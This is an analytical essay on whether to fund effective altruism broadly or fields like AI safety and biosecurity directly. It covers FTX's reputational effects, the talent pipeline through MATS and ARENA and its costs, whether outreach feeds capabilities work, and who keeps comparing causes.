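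When Zabel wrote her memo in 2022, she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come in through the existential risk message alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. There may have been few only because most organisers had been using EA's message until then, rather than existential risk alone.

Robinson's case also doesn't support opening with longtermism. He was attracted by principles about helping others as much as possible, which he first applied to global health and farm animals. His account suggests that who makes the argument can matter as much as its content. An AI safety course can recruit someone like him without teaching the philosophy of future generations, if some of its facilitators visibly care about the problems he already takes seriously.

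## The reputational risks of a shared name and of separate names

A student who likes an AI safety course may have doubts when she learns that its organisers come from EA. In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler considered several reputational arguments for putting fewer resources into EA: FTX may have damaged its name, a scandal at one project may hurt others that share the name, and a movement that ranks causes may provoke hostility and attract reckless people. She thought none of these was a strong reason to move resources to particular fields. The arguments need separate answers, because the public could be indifferent to FTX while professors avoid anything connected with EA.

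### How FTX affected opinions of EA

Koehler doubted that the public felt as badly about EA after FTX as some people assumed. She thought headlines and a few months of Twitter posts were a poor guide, and wanted someone to collect systematic data, such as the number of applications to EA Global and for advice from 80,000 Hours.

Surveys of the American public support her, mainly because so few people know what EA is, though many more claim to. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, by Rethink Priorities, disputes a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which 22 per cent said they were familiar with EA. When Rethink Priorities asked about "globally neutral advocacy", a term its staff had invented, over 12 per cent claimed to have heard of it. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people to explain EA in their own words and judges whether the answers show real knowledge.

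| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claim to have heard of EA | Seem to know what it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | 1–3% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% |

The 2022 figures come from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and its follow-up. The checks have become stricter since then, so the last column isn't evidence that fewer people know about EA.

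In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 65 to 70 per cent of those who knew about EA viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. People who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of about 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. Only one or two per cent of the 5,600 respondents knew about EA, which is between 56 and 112 people, so the percentages could easily be wrong by ten points. People who had heard of FTX may follow the news more closely and have other reasons to dislike EA.

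In *Pulse 2024*, an earlier wave of the survey, Rethink Priorities questioned 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. Nine of them alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was. All nine disliked EA, and they made up over half of everyone who did. FTX may therefore explain much of the hostility among the few people who know about EA. The share of adults who said they had heard of FTX also fell by three points from 2024, to 16 per cent by early 2025.

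Few students connected EA with FTX either. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that in a campus survey after the collapse, between November 2022 and February 2023, 13 of 233 students who had encountered EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. A reader objected that these questions would miss students who thought less of EA because of FTX but didn't bring it up. In May 2023 CEA asked university organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect. Some effect may persist, since a new co-organiser mentioned a couple of recent experiences that seemed related to FTX and other controversies in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (May 2026).

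Jeyapragasan, who compared campus groups, wrote in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that only 20 per cent of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX, citing "a Rethink Priorities survey" without saying which one. The figure doesn't match the campus result, which counts students who brought up FTX unprompted; more would have recognised the name. It also looks low, because if 16 per cent of all adults have heard of FTX, the share is probably well above 20 per cent among people who know a niche movement that FTX's founder publicly promoted. Organisers shouldn't assume from this figure that students who know about EA have missed the scandal.

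The audiences that matter most to a field are harder to assess. Rethink Priorities surveyed more educated and informed Americans in February and March 2023. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* combines those results with surveys of the general public, and reports that attitudes to EA stayed positive but were much less so among people who also knew about FTX. It also repeats a claim that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed. A reader asked whether anyone planned to survey machine learning researchers, Bay Area technologists and academics at leading universities, but learned of no plan to do so. AI safety recruiters most want these people, some of whom are much more likely than the public to know about EA. The 2025 survey found higher awareness of EA among people who had attended elite universities.

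EA's own members reacted much more strongly than the public. *FTX community response survey results* covers 1,312 people who answered questions about FTX in December 2022. Of the 951 who rated their satisfaction with EA both before and after the collapse, 43 per cent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 per cent a higher one. Average satisfaction was still about 7.5 out of 10, but over 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. People who had left EA in disgust were unlikely to answer. About a year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. Forty-six per cent of respondents wanted EA to change more in response to FTX than it already had, while 26 per cent disagreed.

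The loss of trust inside EA could reduce recruitment more than bad press does. People often first hear of EA from a friend or relative, and a member who no longer trusts its leaders may stop recommending it.

### How far a scandal spreads

In a message that Koehler quotes, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours worried that putting many causes under one label makes bad publicity in one area more likely to spread to the others. Koehler answered this together with the complaint about ranking causes, but she said little about how scandals spread.

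Suppose, as an invented example, that four projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a scandal every year. If they have fully separate names, a project suffers only from its own scandals, so its yearly risk of harm is 5 per cent. If they share a name and every scandal hurts all four, a project escapes harm only when none of them has a scandal, so its risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. Now suppose they use separate names, but half of all scandals still spread because people know about their common funders and staff. Each of the other three projects then has a 2.5 per cent chance of harming a given project, whose total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.975³, or about 12 per cent.

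| Arrangement | Chance of harm in one year | Chance of harm at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One shared name | 18.5% | 87% |
| Separate names, half of scandals spread | 12% | 72% |
| Fully separate names | 5% | 40% |

Known ties therefore remove about half of the protection separate names could give. The risk under a shared name also grows with the number of projects. With eight, each would have a 34 per cent chance of harm every year.

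But the calculation assumes that a scandal at another project does as much damage as a scandal at one's own. If it did only a tenth as much, the shared name would raise a project's expected damage by 30 per cent instead of quadrupling it. Fundraisers' experience after FTX's collapse suggests that the damage to other projects can be fairly small. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* gathered anecdotes from people raising money for organisations linked to Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, while a few others had given more to replace FTX's money. The best guess was that fundraising for specific causes had barely suffered, while EA community building had suffered mildly to moderately. This is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that donors can distinguish a cause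 from the movement that promotes it.

A separate name wouldn't have protected the Future Fund's grantees from losing a funder. Those who had received FTX money also faced questions about what they owed its victims. An AI safety organisation that drops the EA name but keeps one dominant donor still faces the risk of losing its funding.

A good reputation can also spread between fields, as global health's once did to existential risk. AI safety needs this less now that it is widely known, but an obscure new field might still benefit from belonging to a movement with visible achievements.

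### Hostility to ranking causes

Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, complained that EA combines global health, catastrophic risk and longtermism in a way that confuses many people. He thought the combination came across as "self-righteous and, for lack of a better term, punchable". Bowerman likewise thought EA drew attacks by implying that its causes were more important than other people's. He thought more people could avoid the arguments about longtermism and priorities if one group were simply trying to make powerful AI go well and another were working on biosecurity.

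Koehler agreed that they could, but suspected that this would be a loss. In her view, the search for the best way to do good is among EA's most attractive features, and people who write favourably about EA often seem fascinated by it. Talking about priorities invites criticism, but it also makes EA more substantive and more open about its reasoning. She suspected that some people no longer wanted to be "punchable" after the criticism that followed FTX. She admitted that she might be overrating the attraction because it had drawn her in.

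Both sides could be right about different audiences. A student choosing a career may enjoy debating whether to work on malaria or AI. A legislator's adviser who wants to know how to test an AI model doesn't need that debate, and may dislike one of EA's other causes. When Rethink Priorities described EA to people who had never heard of it, mentioning global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI, 67 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans responded positively. Only 10 per cent of Republicans responded negatively, and the survey doesn't show which part they objected to. Still, an organisation that needs votes from both parties has some reason to talk about AI alone.

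Single fields have disputes about priorities too. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* reproduces a reply to that article from a funder of campus AI safety work. The funder argued that AI safety and AI ethics were "pulling in the same direction" because algorithmic bias and more extreme harms both come partly from the difficulty of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Critics who think present harms deserve the attention instead can object to an AI safety group as easily as to EA.

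### Whether EA attracts reckless people

Karnofsky also worried that building EA might attract or strengthen people like Bankman-Fried. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* (joshcmorrison, 2023) presents an extreme version of this worry. It calls EA's institutions a likely "but-for cause" of FTX, meaning that FTX would not have existed without them. On that view, EA may share responsibility for about $8 billion of economic damage. The post claims only that community building could plausibly have done more harm than good.

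Koehler found this a weak reason to prefer specific fields. She expected that a movement to save the world from a catastrophic pandemic would attract such people about as much, because she thought large stakes and ambitions drew them. The opposing argument is that cause neutrality focuses attention on "the good" in general, which people associate with utilitarianism, and that utilitarianism attracts people willing to break rules for a good end. Koehler thought this argument was probably partly right, and called her own answer speculation.

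One fraud, even a very large one, can't settle the question. Someone who believes he is preventing human extinction can excuse theft as easily as someone who believes he is maximising wellbeing. How each organisation checks its donors and leaders probably matters more than whether it supports one cause or several, and Koehler expected the precautions to be similar either way.

A community's growth may predict reputational problems better than its breadth does. *Are there diseconomies of scale in the reputation of communities?*, an EA Forum post from July 2023, suggests that as outreach expands, new members may be less dedicated and may eventually include "grifters and bad actors". The same would apply to a field such as AI safety, whose money and prestige are rising quickly.

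A field can also produce scandals of its own. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan worried that writing and recruitment by people concerned about AI had significantly sped up capabilities work (work that makes AI more powerful), possibly more than it had helped with safety. If the public came to share that view, AI safety's reputation would suffer first, whether or not the field used EA's name. Koehler added that with fewer sceptical EAs around, AI safety would face less criticism from within, which could make this kind of mistake more likely.

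Scandals can also spread from AI to EA. Sixty-two per cent of Americans in the 2025 survey had heard of OpenAI, which Rethink Priorities classed as EA-related because of EA's links with AI safety and because EA principles had reportedly motivated some current or former board members. A self-described outsider who commented on *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* had known the term "effective altruism" since student days, but only looked into it after "the whole OpenAI scandal". Far more people can hear about trouble at a famous AI company than about trouble at an EA charity, so giving AI safety a separate name might sometimes protect EA's reputation.

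### Separate names and known ties

Separate names have not stopped outsiders from noticing who pays for AI safety groups. The MIT and Harvard groups don't have EA in their names, but *Are we cooked?* (2026), a participant's reflections on a workshop they ran, describes them as part of a network funded mostly by EA community groups such as Open Philanthropy. The participant was friendly and called the groups pivotal to AI safety, but hostile readers can make the same connection. The Washington Post article was about EA groups, yet a funder responded by defending its AI safety grants. One critic, writing after FTX's collapse, accused EA of driving a race towards harmful AI in the name of safety. These cases are too few to show how often journalists or politicians use the connection against a group.

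Some organisations, such as the former Longtermism Fund, have nevertheless dropped the older labels, though not always to escape the association with FTX. A new name can be useful even when everyone knows the group is tied to EA. Jeyapragasan pointed out that student groups sometimes pay organisers, rent offices or hold workshops at large venues. Such spending looks odd for a charity, but less so for a technical programme. He thought a separate AI safety group could make the spending more acceptable and would at least spare EA some of the criticism. A student who wants to learn about AI can also join such a group without appearing to endorse EA's views on animals or charity.

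A separate name becomes a reputational risk if a group seems to be hiding its link to EA. Hiding the link would gain the group almost nothing with the general public. If 1 to 2 per cent of adults know about EA and 20 to 28 per cent of those dislike it, an open link would put off between two and six people in every thousand. The group has more to gain from concealment with expert audiences. As an invented example, suppose half of a group of AI researchers know about EA and a quarter of those dislike it enough to stay away. Openness then loses one researcher in eight. If discovering a concealed link would put off four in ten, openness loses fewer researchers whenever the chance of discovery is above about 31 per cent. Discovery is likely when funders publish their grants and the researchers know people in the field.

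The organisers of an AI safety course can leave EA off their posters and describe the course by its subject, while still being open about the connection by listing their funders on the website and answering questions about their motives. Removing EA funders from the website, or training staff to avoid such questions, gives critics more to criticise than the connection itself.

### Branding and trust

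CEA's leaders treat the damage from FTX partly as a failure of communication. In their strategy, Zach and Oscar wrote that EA had let its critics define it and had invested too little in telling its own stories. They argued that opinions of EA are not fixed because public awareness of it is low. They wanted people to be able to work outside EA "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations", and planned a larger communications team to promote honest and positive messages.

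In 2026 a former CEA staff member objected that FTX was a failure of trust more than of branding. This person had managed CEA's grants to community builders until 2021 and had worked for one of the EA Funds until March 2026. They argued that many of EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so the resulting loss of trust was at least partly deserved. In their view, better publicity can correct misunderstandings about EA, but repairing trust requires changes to governance, transparency and accountability. They acknowledged that CEA had done some valuable work on such changes, but thought it had given priority to growth and the brand.

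The surveys fit this objection fairly well. Most of the public never connected EA with FTX, while EA's members lost confidence in its leaders and hadn't regained it a year later. Rebranding would do little for members who already know the history. CEA can reasonably reply that most members said they still trusted EA organisations, and that newcomers who have never heard of EA have no trust to lose. But newcomers eventually meet older members and may ask them about FTX.

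One reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* suggested that the lasting damage would depend on whether EA organisations published proper investigations, fixed the problems they found and dealt fairly with FTX's victims. Another said that leaders manage a crisis well when they quickly say what needs to change and then change it. In June 2023, that reader couldn't think of any major change that anyone had proposed or made.

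The objection implies that donors to a general movement should look at its oversight before paying for publicity. It also implies that a new name alone does not make a new AI safety or biosecurity organisation safer, because the organisation can repeat the same mistake if the same few people choose its leaders and approve its grants. Separate organisations reduce that danger only if their boards can refuse a donor and dismiss a chief executive without those people's permission.

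The former staff member also thought that recruiting directly for AI safety was more honest than growing EA in the hope that people would end up working on it. This would be a reason to use a field's own name even if FTX had never collapsed. It applies only to organisers who have already decided which cause newcomers should choose.

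## Whether a field can use the people it attracts: AI safety and biosecurity

An organiser who has settled on AI safety can still attract more people than the field can train or employ. If 2,000 people apply for 120 research placements, doubling the number of applicants fills no more placements and raises the number of people turned away from 1,880 to 3,880. So before paying for more outreach, a funder needs to know which stage of training or hiring most limits how many people can enter the field.

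### From a first course to a research placement

Introductory training in AI safety is available to many people, and it is expanding. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that BlueDot plans to teach AI safety fundamentals to 100,000 people over four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year. TARA runs a 14-week, part-time technical course for people who can't leave their jobs or families, and was raising money for another round. TARA describes a massive gap between courses like BlueDot's and technical training.

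ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills that safety research requires. ARENA reported about 370 applicants for 30 places in early 2026. The round that began in May had 571 applicants, of whom 27 started and 26 finished. Few of the 26 were newcomers. Twelve had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. At the end, six had full-time jobs in the field lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended.

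ARENA's few places probably don't limit the field much, because people can learn the material without it. Participants guessed that this would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, so the course saved each of them less than five. (One of them thought the real benefit was the structure, without which the studying might not have happened.)

A research placement is harder to replace. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that employers want a finished piece of research and a reference from someone they trust. MATS fellows can get both. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, and 21 with giving them a mentor's reference. The sample was small, and alumni with successful careers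 were probably more likely to respond.

| Step | Example | Applicants | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot's plan | – | about 22,000 a year |
| Technical training | ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 |
| Mentored research | MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 |

The MATS figures come from an unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026). About 600 of the 2,200 applicants reached the stage where mentors ranked them, and another 63 went on a waiting list. A cohort has about 100 mentors, so each takes little more than one fellow. People often apply to several programmes, which Kidd encourages, so adding up applications would overstate the number of people trying to enter the field.

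More applicants could still improve the quality of those admitted, but probably not by much. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. If the figure is 25 per cent (a correlation of 0.5) and ability follows a bell curve, doubling the applicants for the same 120 places would raise the average fellow's ability by about 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to about a centimetre in men's height. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because MATS could measure the correlation only among people it had admitted. Mentors' ratings stayed at around 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, though mentors may have expected more as standards rose.

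### Jobs and the people who can manage them

Kidd estimated that the AI safety field grows by about 25 per cent a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70 per cent. If applications grow by 50 per cent a year and jobs by 25 per cent, the number of applicants per job doubles in just under four years.

His growth rate seems to describe technical research better than the field as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical side grew from 300 full-time workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26 per cent a year, while non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500, or about 71 per cent a year. A reader of the analysis thought the count was probably much too low because it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

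Growth of 25 per cent a year would add 150 jobs to a field of 600 technical workers in the first year. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. If each has 120 fellows and 80 per cent of them go into AI safety, MATS alone will produce 288 people a year who need work. Some will go into policy, some will replace people who leave, and the real field may be twice the size of the estimate. Even so, jobs could easily be a tighter limit than research placements.

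Employers nevertheless tell Kidd that they have money and can't find people good enough to hire. He attributes this to the time each new employee takes from a manager. At some AI companies a manager already supervises 10 to 20 people, so employers look for recruits who can soon lead others. Someone who has retrained moderately well can therefore fail to find a job while employers complain of a shortage. Kidd expected management to become the scarcest skill within a year or two, as AI tools take over more of the programming.

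This changes which recruits are worth paying for. An experienced manager who can supervise ten researchers allows the field to take on ten more, whereas another promising undergraduate adds to the number waiting for a place. Founders also create places for others. Timaeus, a safety research organisation, started with a grant of $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund chose this success as an example while raising money, so it isn't a typical return. But 10 per cent of MATS alumni from before 2025 had founded an AI safety organisation or team, according to Kidd's own fundraising appeal.

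### What $1 million buys

Research placements are the narrowest step with a published cost. Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so $1 million pays for about 24.5 fellows. He also reports that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. The table starts from his two figures, and its last two rows add invented assumptions about what would have happened without the grant.

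| Assumption | New AI safety workers for $1 million | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety | 19.6 | $51,000 |
| Half of those would have done so anyway | 9.8 | $102,000 |
| Half of the remaining jobs would have gone to someone who now leaves the field | 4.9 | $204,000 |

The third row matters if the number of jobs is fixed or nearly fixed, because helping one person get a job then means someone else does not. A funder who thinks employers are short of good candidates can stop at the second row.

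These costs may be too low. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, and it isn't clear whether the $40,800 covers this. If it doesn't, the extension could add a lot. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists extension costs of $7,680 a month for stipends and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Six months of stipends and housing for three-quarters of fellows would add about $34,600 per admitted fellow, raising the cost in the last row from $204,000 to about $377,000, not counting computing.

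The 80 per cent rate also comes from older and smaller cohorts. The additional people admitted with more funding might do worse on average, but applications predict so little that those on the waiting list may be nearly as good as the last people to get offers.

If the same $1 million went to introductory courses, and MATS didn't expand, the number of MATS fellows would stay the same. The courses could still help people who don't need a placement, such as an official who moves into AI policy or a security engineer whose employer has safety work for her. BlueDot also offers grants of up to $10,000 to people in its community whose work is under way but held up by a specific cost, according to *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*. A funder who prefers introductory courses should ask how many participants took one of these routes.

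### How biosecurity differs

BlueDot's biosecurity course is much like its AI courses. It takes 30 hours, and participants pay what they want. According to *Biosecurity course*, those who write strong final proposals can receive $10,000 to $50,000 and an invitation to work alongside others in London. MATS added a biosecurity track to its ten-week autumn 2026 fellowship, with a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

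The professions behind these courses, however, are much older than the movement. Epidemiologists, microbiologists, doctors and laboratory safety officers already work to prevent outbreaks, and they have their own degrees, journals and career ladders. America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has trained outbreak investigators, mostly doctors, vets and scientists with doctorates, through its Epidemic Intelligence Service since 1951. AI safety had to create its own research placements because universities rarely taught the subject. A biosecurity funder can often use existing training and pay only to redirect scientists from ordinary infections to the worst pandemics.

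Credentials matter more in biosecurity as a result. MATS takes people without a degree (about a fifth of its fellows, by Kidd's account) if they can show good research. A health ministry can't hire a self-taught 22-year-old as a medical epidemiologist, however good her research. Many of the employers are governments, which may require citizenship or a security clearance and take many months to hire. But governments also pay the salaries. If a philanthropist pays to train an epidemiologist for a move to the pandemic-preparedness office in her own ministry, the ministry can pay her salary for the next twenty years, though the government may abolish the office in its next budget.

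Dangerous information also limits how openly biosecurity can recruit and teach. ARENA's participants learn by reproducing important results and building a small language model. The equivalent in biology could be a lesson in making a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 American biosecurity advisers asked two journals to withhold details of how researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The advisers relented the next year, and the journals published revised papers with the methods, but experts still disagree about cases like this. Organisers have even less reason to run an open competition for the most frightening idea. Newcomers also can't show employers their most sensitive work by putting it online, so employers have to rely more on degrees and personal references.

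The AI safety model therefore best suits the parts of biosecurity that people can discuss freely, such as air filtration, protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and much of policy. An engineer without a biology degree can help improve masks after a short course and a few months with a mentor. For laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and for senior government posts, it makes more sense to recruit people who already have the qualifications. There will be fewer of them than applicants to an open course, so application numbers are an even poorer measure of success here than in AI safety. The figure of $51,000 per worker doesn't apply to biosecurity. MATS scheduled its first biosecurity track for autumn 2026, so that track has no careers to count yet.

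### Whether AI safety outreach supplies capabilities work

People with the skills for AI safety work can also earn a very good salary making AI more powerful, a problem that biosecurity mostly lacks. ARENA therefore selects people partly for how likely they are to choose safety over general AI development.

In June 2023, readers of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* tried to estimate how often recruits go into capabilities research instead of safety. Jeyapragasan's intuition was that outreach could produce perhaps more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and still do good, because so many people were already rushing into AI. One commenter put the actual figure between one capabilities researcher for every ten safety researchers and one for every fifty, with a best guess of one for every twenty, but didn't really trust these numbers. Another would have been surprised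 if capabilities researchers were as rare as one in ten, and thought they knew specific people who had gone into capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs. A third had heard MATS participants joke about having to do the same.

Someone also gave a figure of 20 to 1 in the other direction, but this was the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers worldwide. Nobody had data on the people recruited through outreach.

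The commenters also disagreed about how many recruits go into capabilities and how much harm each of them does. Jeyapragasan's threshold of ten to one implies that an extra capabilities researcher does about a tenth as much harm as a safety researcher does good. That is plausible if the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as capable. At that level of harm, if outreach produces one capabilities researcher for every twenty safety researchers, the harm cancels only 0.5 per cent of the benefit. If outreach produces equal numbers of each, and a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the benefit disappears.

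Later employment data are somewhat reassuring about people who complete a research placement. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni who had finished the full programme before the winter of 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at Anthropic, and one of them also did alignment work. The third was helping with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which does not seem to be capabilities work.

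According to Kidd's more recent figures, 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety and 98 per cent are employed. That means at most roughly 18 per cent work on capabilities, or one for every four or five in safety. This estimate relies on the alumni's own descriptions of their work. The 2025 survey doesn't help, because it counts people at a "frontier lab" without defining the term or separating those who make models safer from those who make them more capable.

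These figures also leave out the people MATS turned away. About 2,080 of the summer 2026 applicants received no offer, and many had learned machine learning to apply. If 5 per cent of them took capabilities jobs they would never otherwise have considered, that would be 104 people, compared with the 96 fellows expected to work in safety at the 80 per cent rate. The 5 per cent is invented, and many of these people were probably heading for the AI industry anyway. But the objection is strongest where outreach attracts far more people than there are places for. A funder could reduce the risk by paying for placements before advertising, and could measure it cheaply by surveying a random sample of rejected applicants about their work two years later.

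Counting careers misses that safety work can also speed up AI through the techniques it produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a safety technique and helped make ChatGPT useful enough to start a boom. Kidd calls all safety work capabilities work. He was undecided about this technique, though he thought someone else would soon have developed it. This effect depends more on what a field researches than on how it recruits, so it applies equally to someone who reached AI safety through EA.

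### When concern becomes mainstream

In 2023 Jeyapragasan thought rising public attention might make outreach much less valuable than it had been six months earlier. Attention has grown a great deal since. TARA counts almost six million views of an 80,000 Hours documentary, and Kidd believed applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370 per cent a year.

In the MATS calculation, each additional worker costs $102,000 if half the fellows would have entered the field anyway. If attention to AI raises that share to 80 per cent, the cost rises to $255,000, even though the programme is as good as before. An introductory course loses value in the same way, probably faster, because someone worried by the news can find a reading list more easily than a mentor.

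Neglectedness depends on how much useful work people are doing, though, and concern can rise for years before the work catches up. Rising concern can even make additional work more valuable for a while. When many people are worried and few can act on it, funders who pay for mentors and new organisations have more people to draw on. One commenter in the 2023 discussion similarly thought that providing better arguments, more safety organisations and better material for working engineers mattered more than persuading individual students to care.

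More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it launched in July 2026, about as many people as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in the entire AI safety field a year earlier. Some signers presumably work on the companies' safety teams and so appear in both numbers, and signing a letter takes far less commitment than changing jobs. But concern on this scale inside the industry means recruiters no longer have to start by persuading engineers that there is a problem.

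The number of signatures doesn't show why the signers became concerned. Some may have joined an EA group as students, taken a BlueDot course or completed a MATS fellowship before their companies hired them. Others may have started to worry only when they saw what their own models could do. If most belong to the first group, past outreach deserves part of the credit for the letter, and cutting it could mean fewer concerned employees in ten years. If most belong to the second, people in the industry are becoming concerned without outreach. Asking a few hundred signers when they first became worried, and what they had read or attended by then, would help show which group is larger.

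Either way, some of these employees have the experience the field lacks. An engineer who has run a team for five years could mentor fellows or manage researchers without first taking an introductory course. She might need a nonprofit that can match her salary, or a part-time mentoring role that her employer allows.

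## Keeping people able and willing to compare causes

An engineer who joins AI safety after years at an AI company may never have asked whether malaria or factory farming deserves her time more, and she can do her new job without asking. But donors and career advisers need someone to keep comparing causes, because which cause most deserves support may change. If each cause has its own separate field, few people may be in a position to notice.

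### What may go missing when causes separate

In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler argued that people find it much harder to ask whether their whole field is a good idea when neither they nor those around them are consciously trying to do good in general. A biosecurity researcher can tell a colleague fairly comfortably that his vaccine project is weak, but if she says that pandemics are no longer the most important problem, she is questioning both their careers. Koehler admitted that EA has sometimes encouraged groupthink by accident, but she expected more of it in separate fields.

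One reader of her memo attributed the problem to incentives. People at a single-cause organisation share some beliefs about the cause, and they seem to need very strong reasons to announce that their own work has become less important, because fundraising always gives them a reason not to. An organisation that covers several causes can give one lower priority and survive. 80,000 Hours did this in 2025, but by concentrating on AI it has since taken on the same incentive as a single-cause organisation. The reader preferred how Founders Pledge works, with researchers on different causes sharing a team. Global health researchers there learn to accept riskier bets, and those who study climate change have to compare it with other risks.

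A separate field can still draw criticism from outside, for instance from universities, but AI safety has partly cut itself off from academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths. Closer ties to universities would only partly replace what Koehler values, because academic reviewers will criticize an experiment's design but rarely argue that the money should have gone to another cause, such as bed nets.

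People can also forget why they entered a field. Mjreard worries that AI safety organisations are moderating their aims to win allies, and may never return to existential risk as they intend. Mjreard had several times met people who had finished a BlueDot course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. Someone who replied said that people can drift without choosing to, because seeking status among EAs means working to reduce existential risk, while in government or the technology industry status comes from prestigious jobs and topical issues. These are anecdotes and speculation, but an organisation could check by asking its graduates what they think the main risks are.

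Separate fields may also make people less willing to move between causes. Koehler thought many people wrongly believe they must have worked in a field forever to contribute to it, and that EA weakens this belief because its members hear about jobs and meet colleagues in several fields. Robinson cites a 2019 survey of EAs in which 42 per cent of respondents had prioritised a different cause when they first joined, and infers that thousands of people have changed causes. The case for recruiting generalists depends heavily on how many people actually switch, but the survey measured changes in priorities, not jobs. It also missed anyone who left EA when they changed their mind, and there is no comparable figure for people who entered through a single field.

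Some questions fall between fields, such as Koehler's example of how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. An AI researcher may know nothing about early-warning systems, a nuclear specialist may know little about AI, and a funder of either field may think the question belongs to the other. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* raises another question, whether companies' promises to treat animals better would still hold in a world transformed by AI. Those promises would be worthless if an AI seized power.

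A single-cause organisation can take up such a question too. *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, by the animal advocacy group Anima International, announces a new team to make sure that AI goes well for animals. Koehler's worry therefore seems too broad. An animal charity has good reason to ask what AI means for animals, but much less reason to ask whether its donors should support general AI safety instead, even if that would help animals most.

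The last loss concerns problems that don't yet have a field. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill writes that there is almost no pipeline into many neglected problems, such as the welfare of AI systems or the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. He compares these problems to AI takeover and biosecurity in about 2014. AI safety now has MATS and other fellowships, and some employers offer technical researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. He expects most people who care about the neglected problems to work on something else for now and switch when there are organisations to join. Until those organisations exist, someone has to keep these people in touch with the problems they care about. A general movement can do that through its forum and conferences, while a field mostly brings together people who already work in it.

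### The umbrella's record in starting fields

Robinson says the EA community campaigned for farmed animals and focused early on pandemics and AI safety because it was open-minded and paid attention to neglected problems, but he gives no evidence for this. All three causes had advocates before EA got its name in 2011, so the movement's contribution depends on how much smaller or later each field would have been without it.

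Farmed animal welfare would certainly have existed without EA donors. Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and Californians voted in 2008 to ban cages in which hens can't spread their wings. EA donors changed where the money went, favouring campaigns to make factory farms somewhat less cruel and showing little interest in sanctuaries for rescued animals. Some activists resented this because they thought modest reforms made campaigners complicit in the abuse that remained. According to *Corporate campaigns work*, almost everyone who investigates such campaigns thoroughly seems to find them exceptionally cost-effective, at least in the short term. If so, redirecting an existing field may have done as much good as founding a new one.

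EA can claim the least credit for pandemic preparedness. Governments had already been training outbreak investigators for decades, and Johns Hopkins University founded a centre for defence against biological weapons in 1998. Covid-19 would have drawn attention to the subject in 2020 whatever EA had done. The movement's main contribution was probably to direct people and money to work on the worst engineered pandemics, which health agencies busy with ordinary infections had less reason to prioritise.

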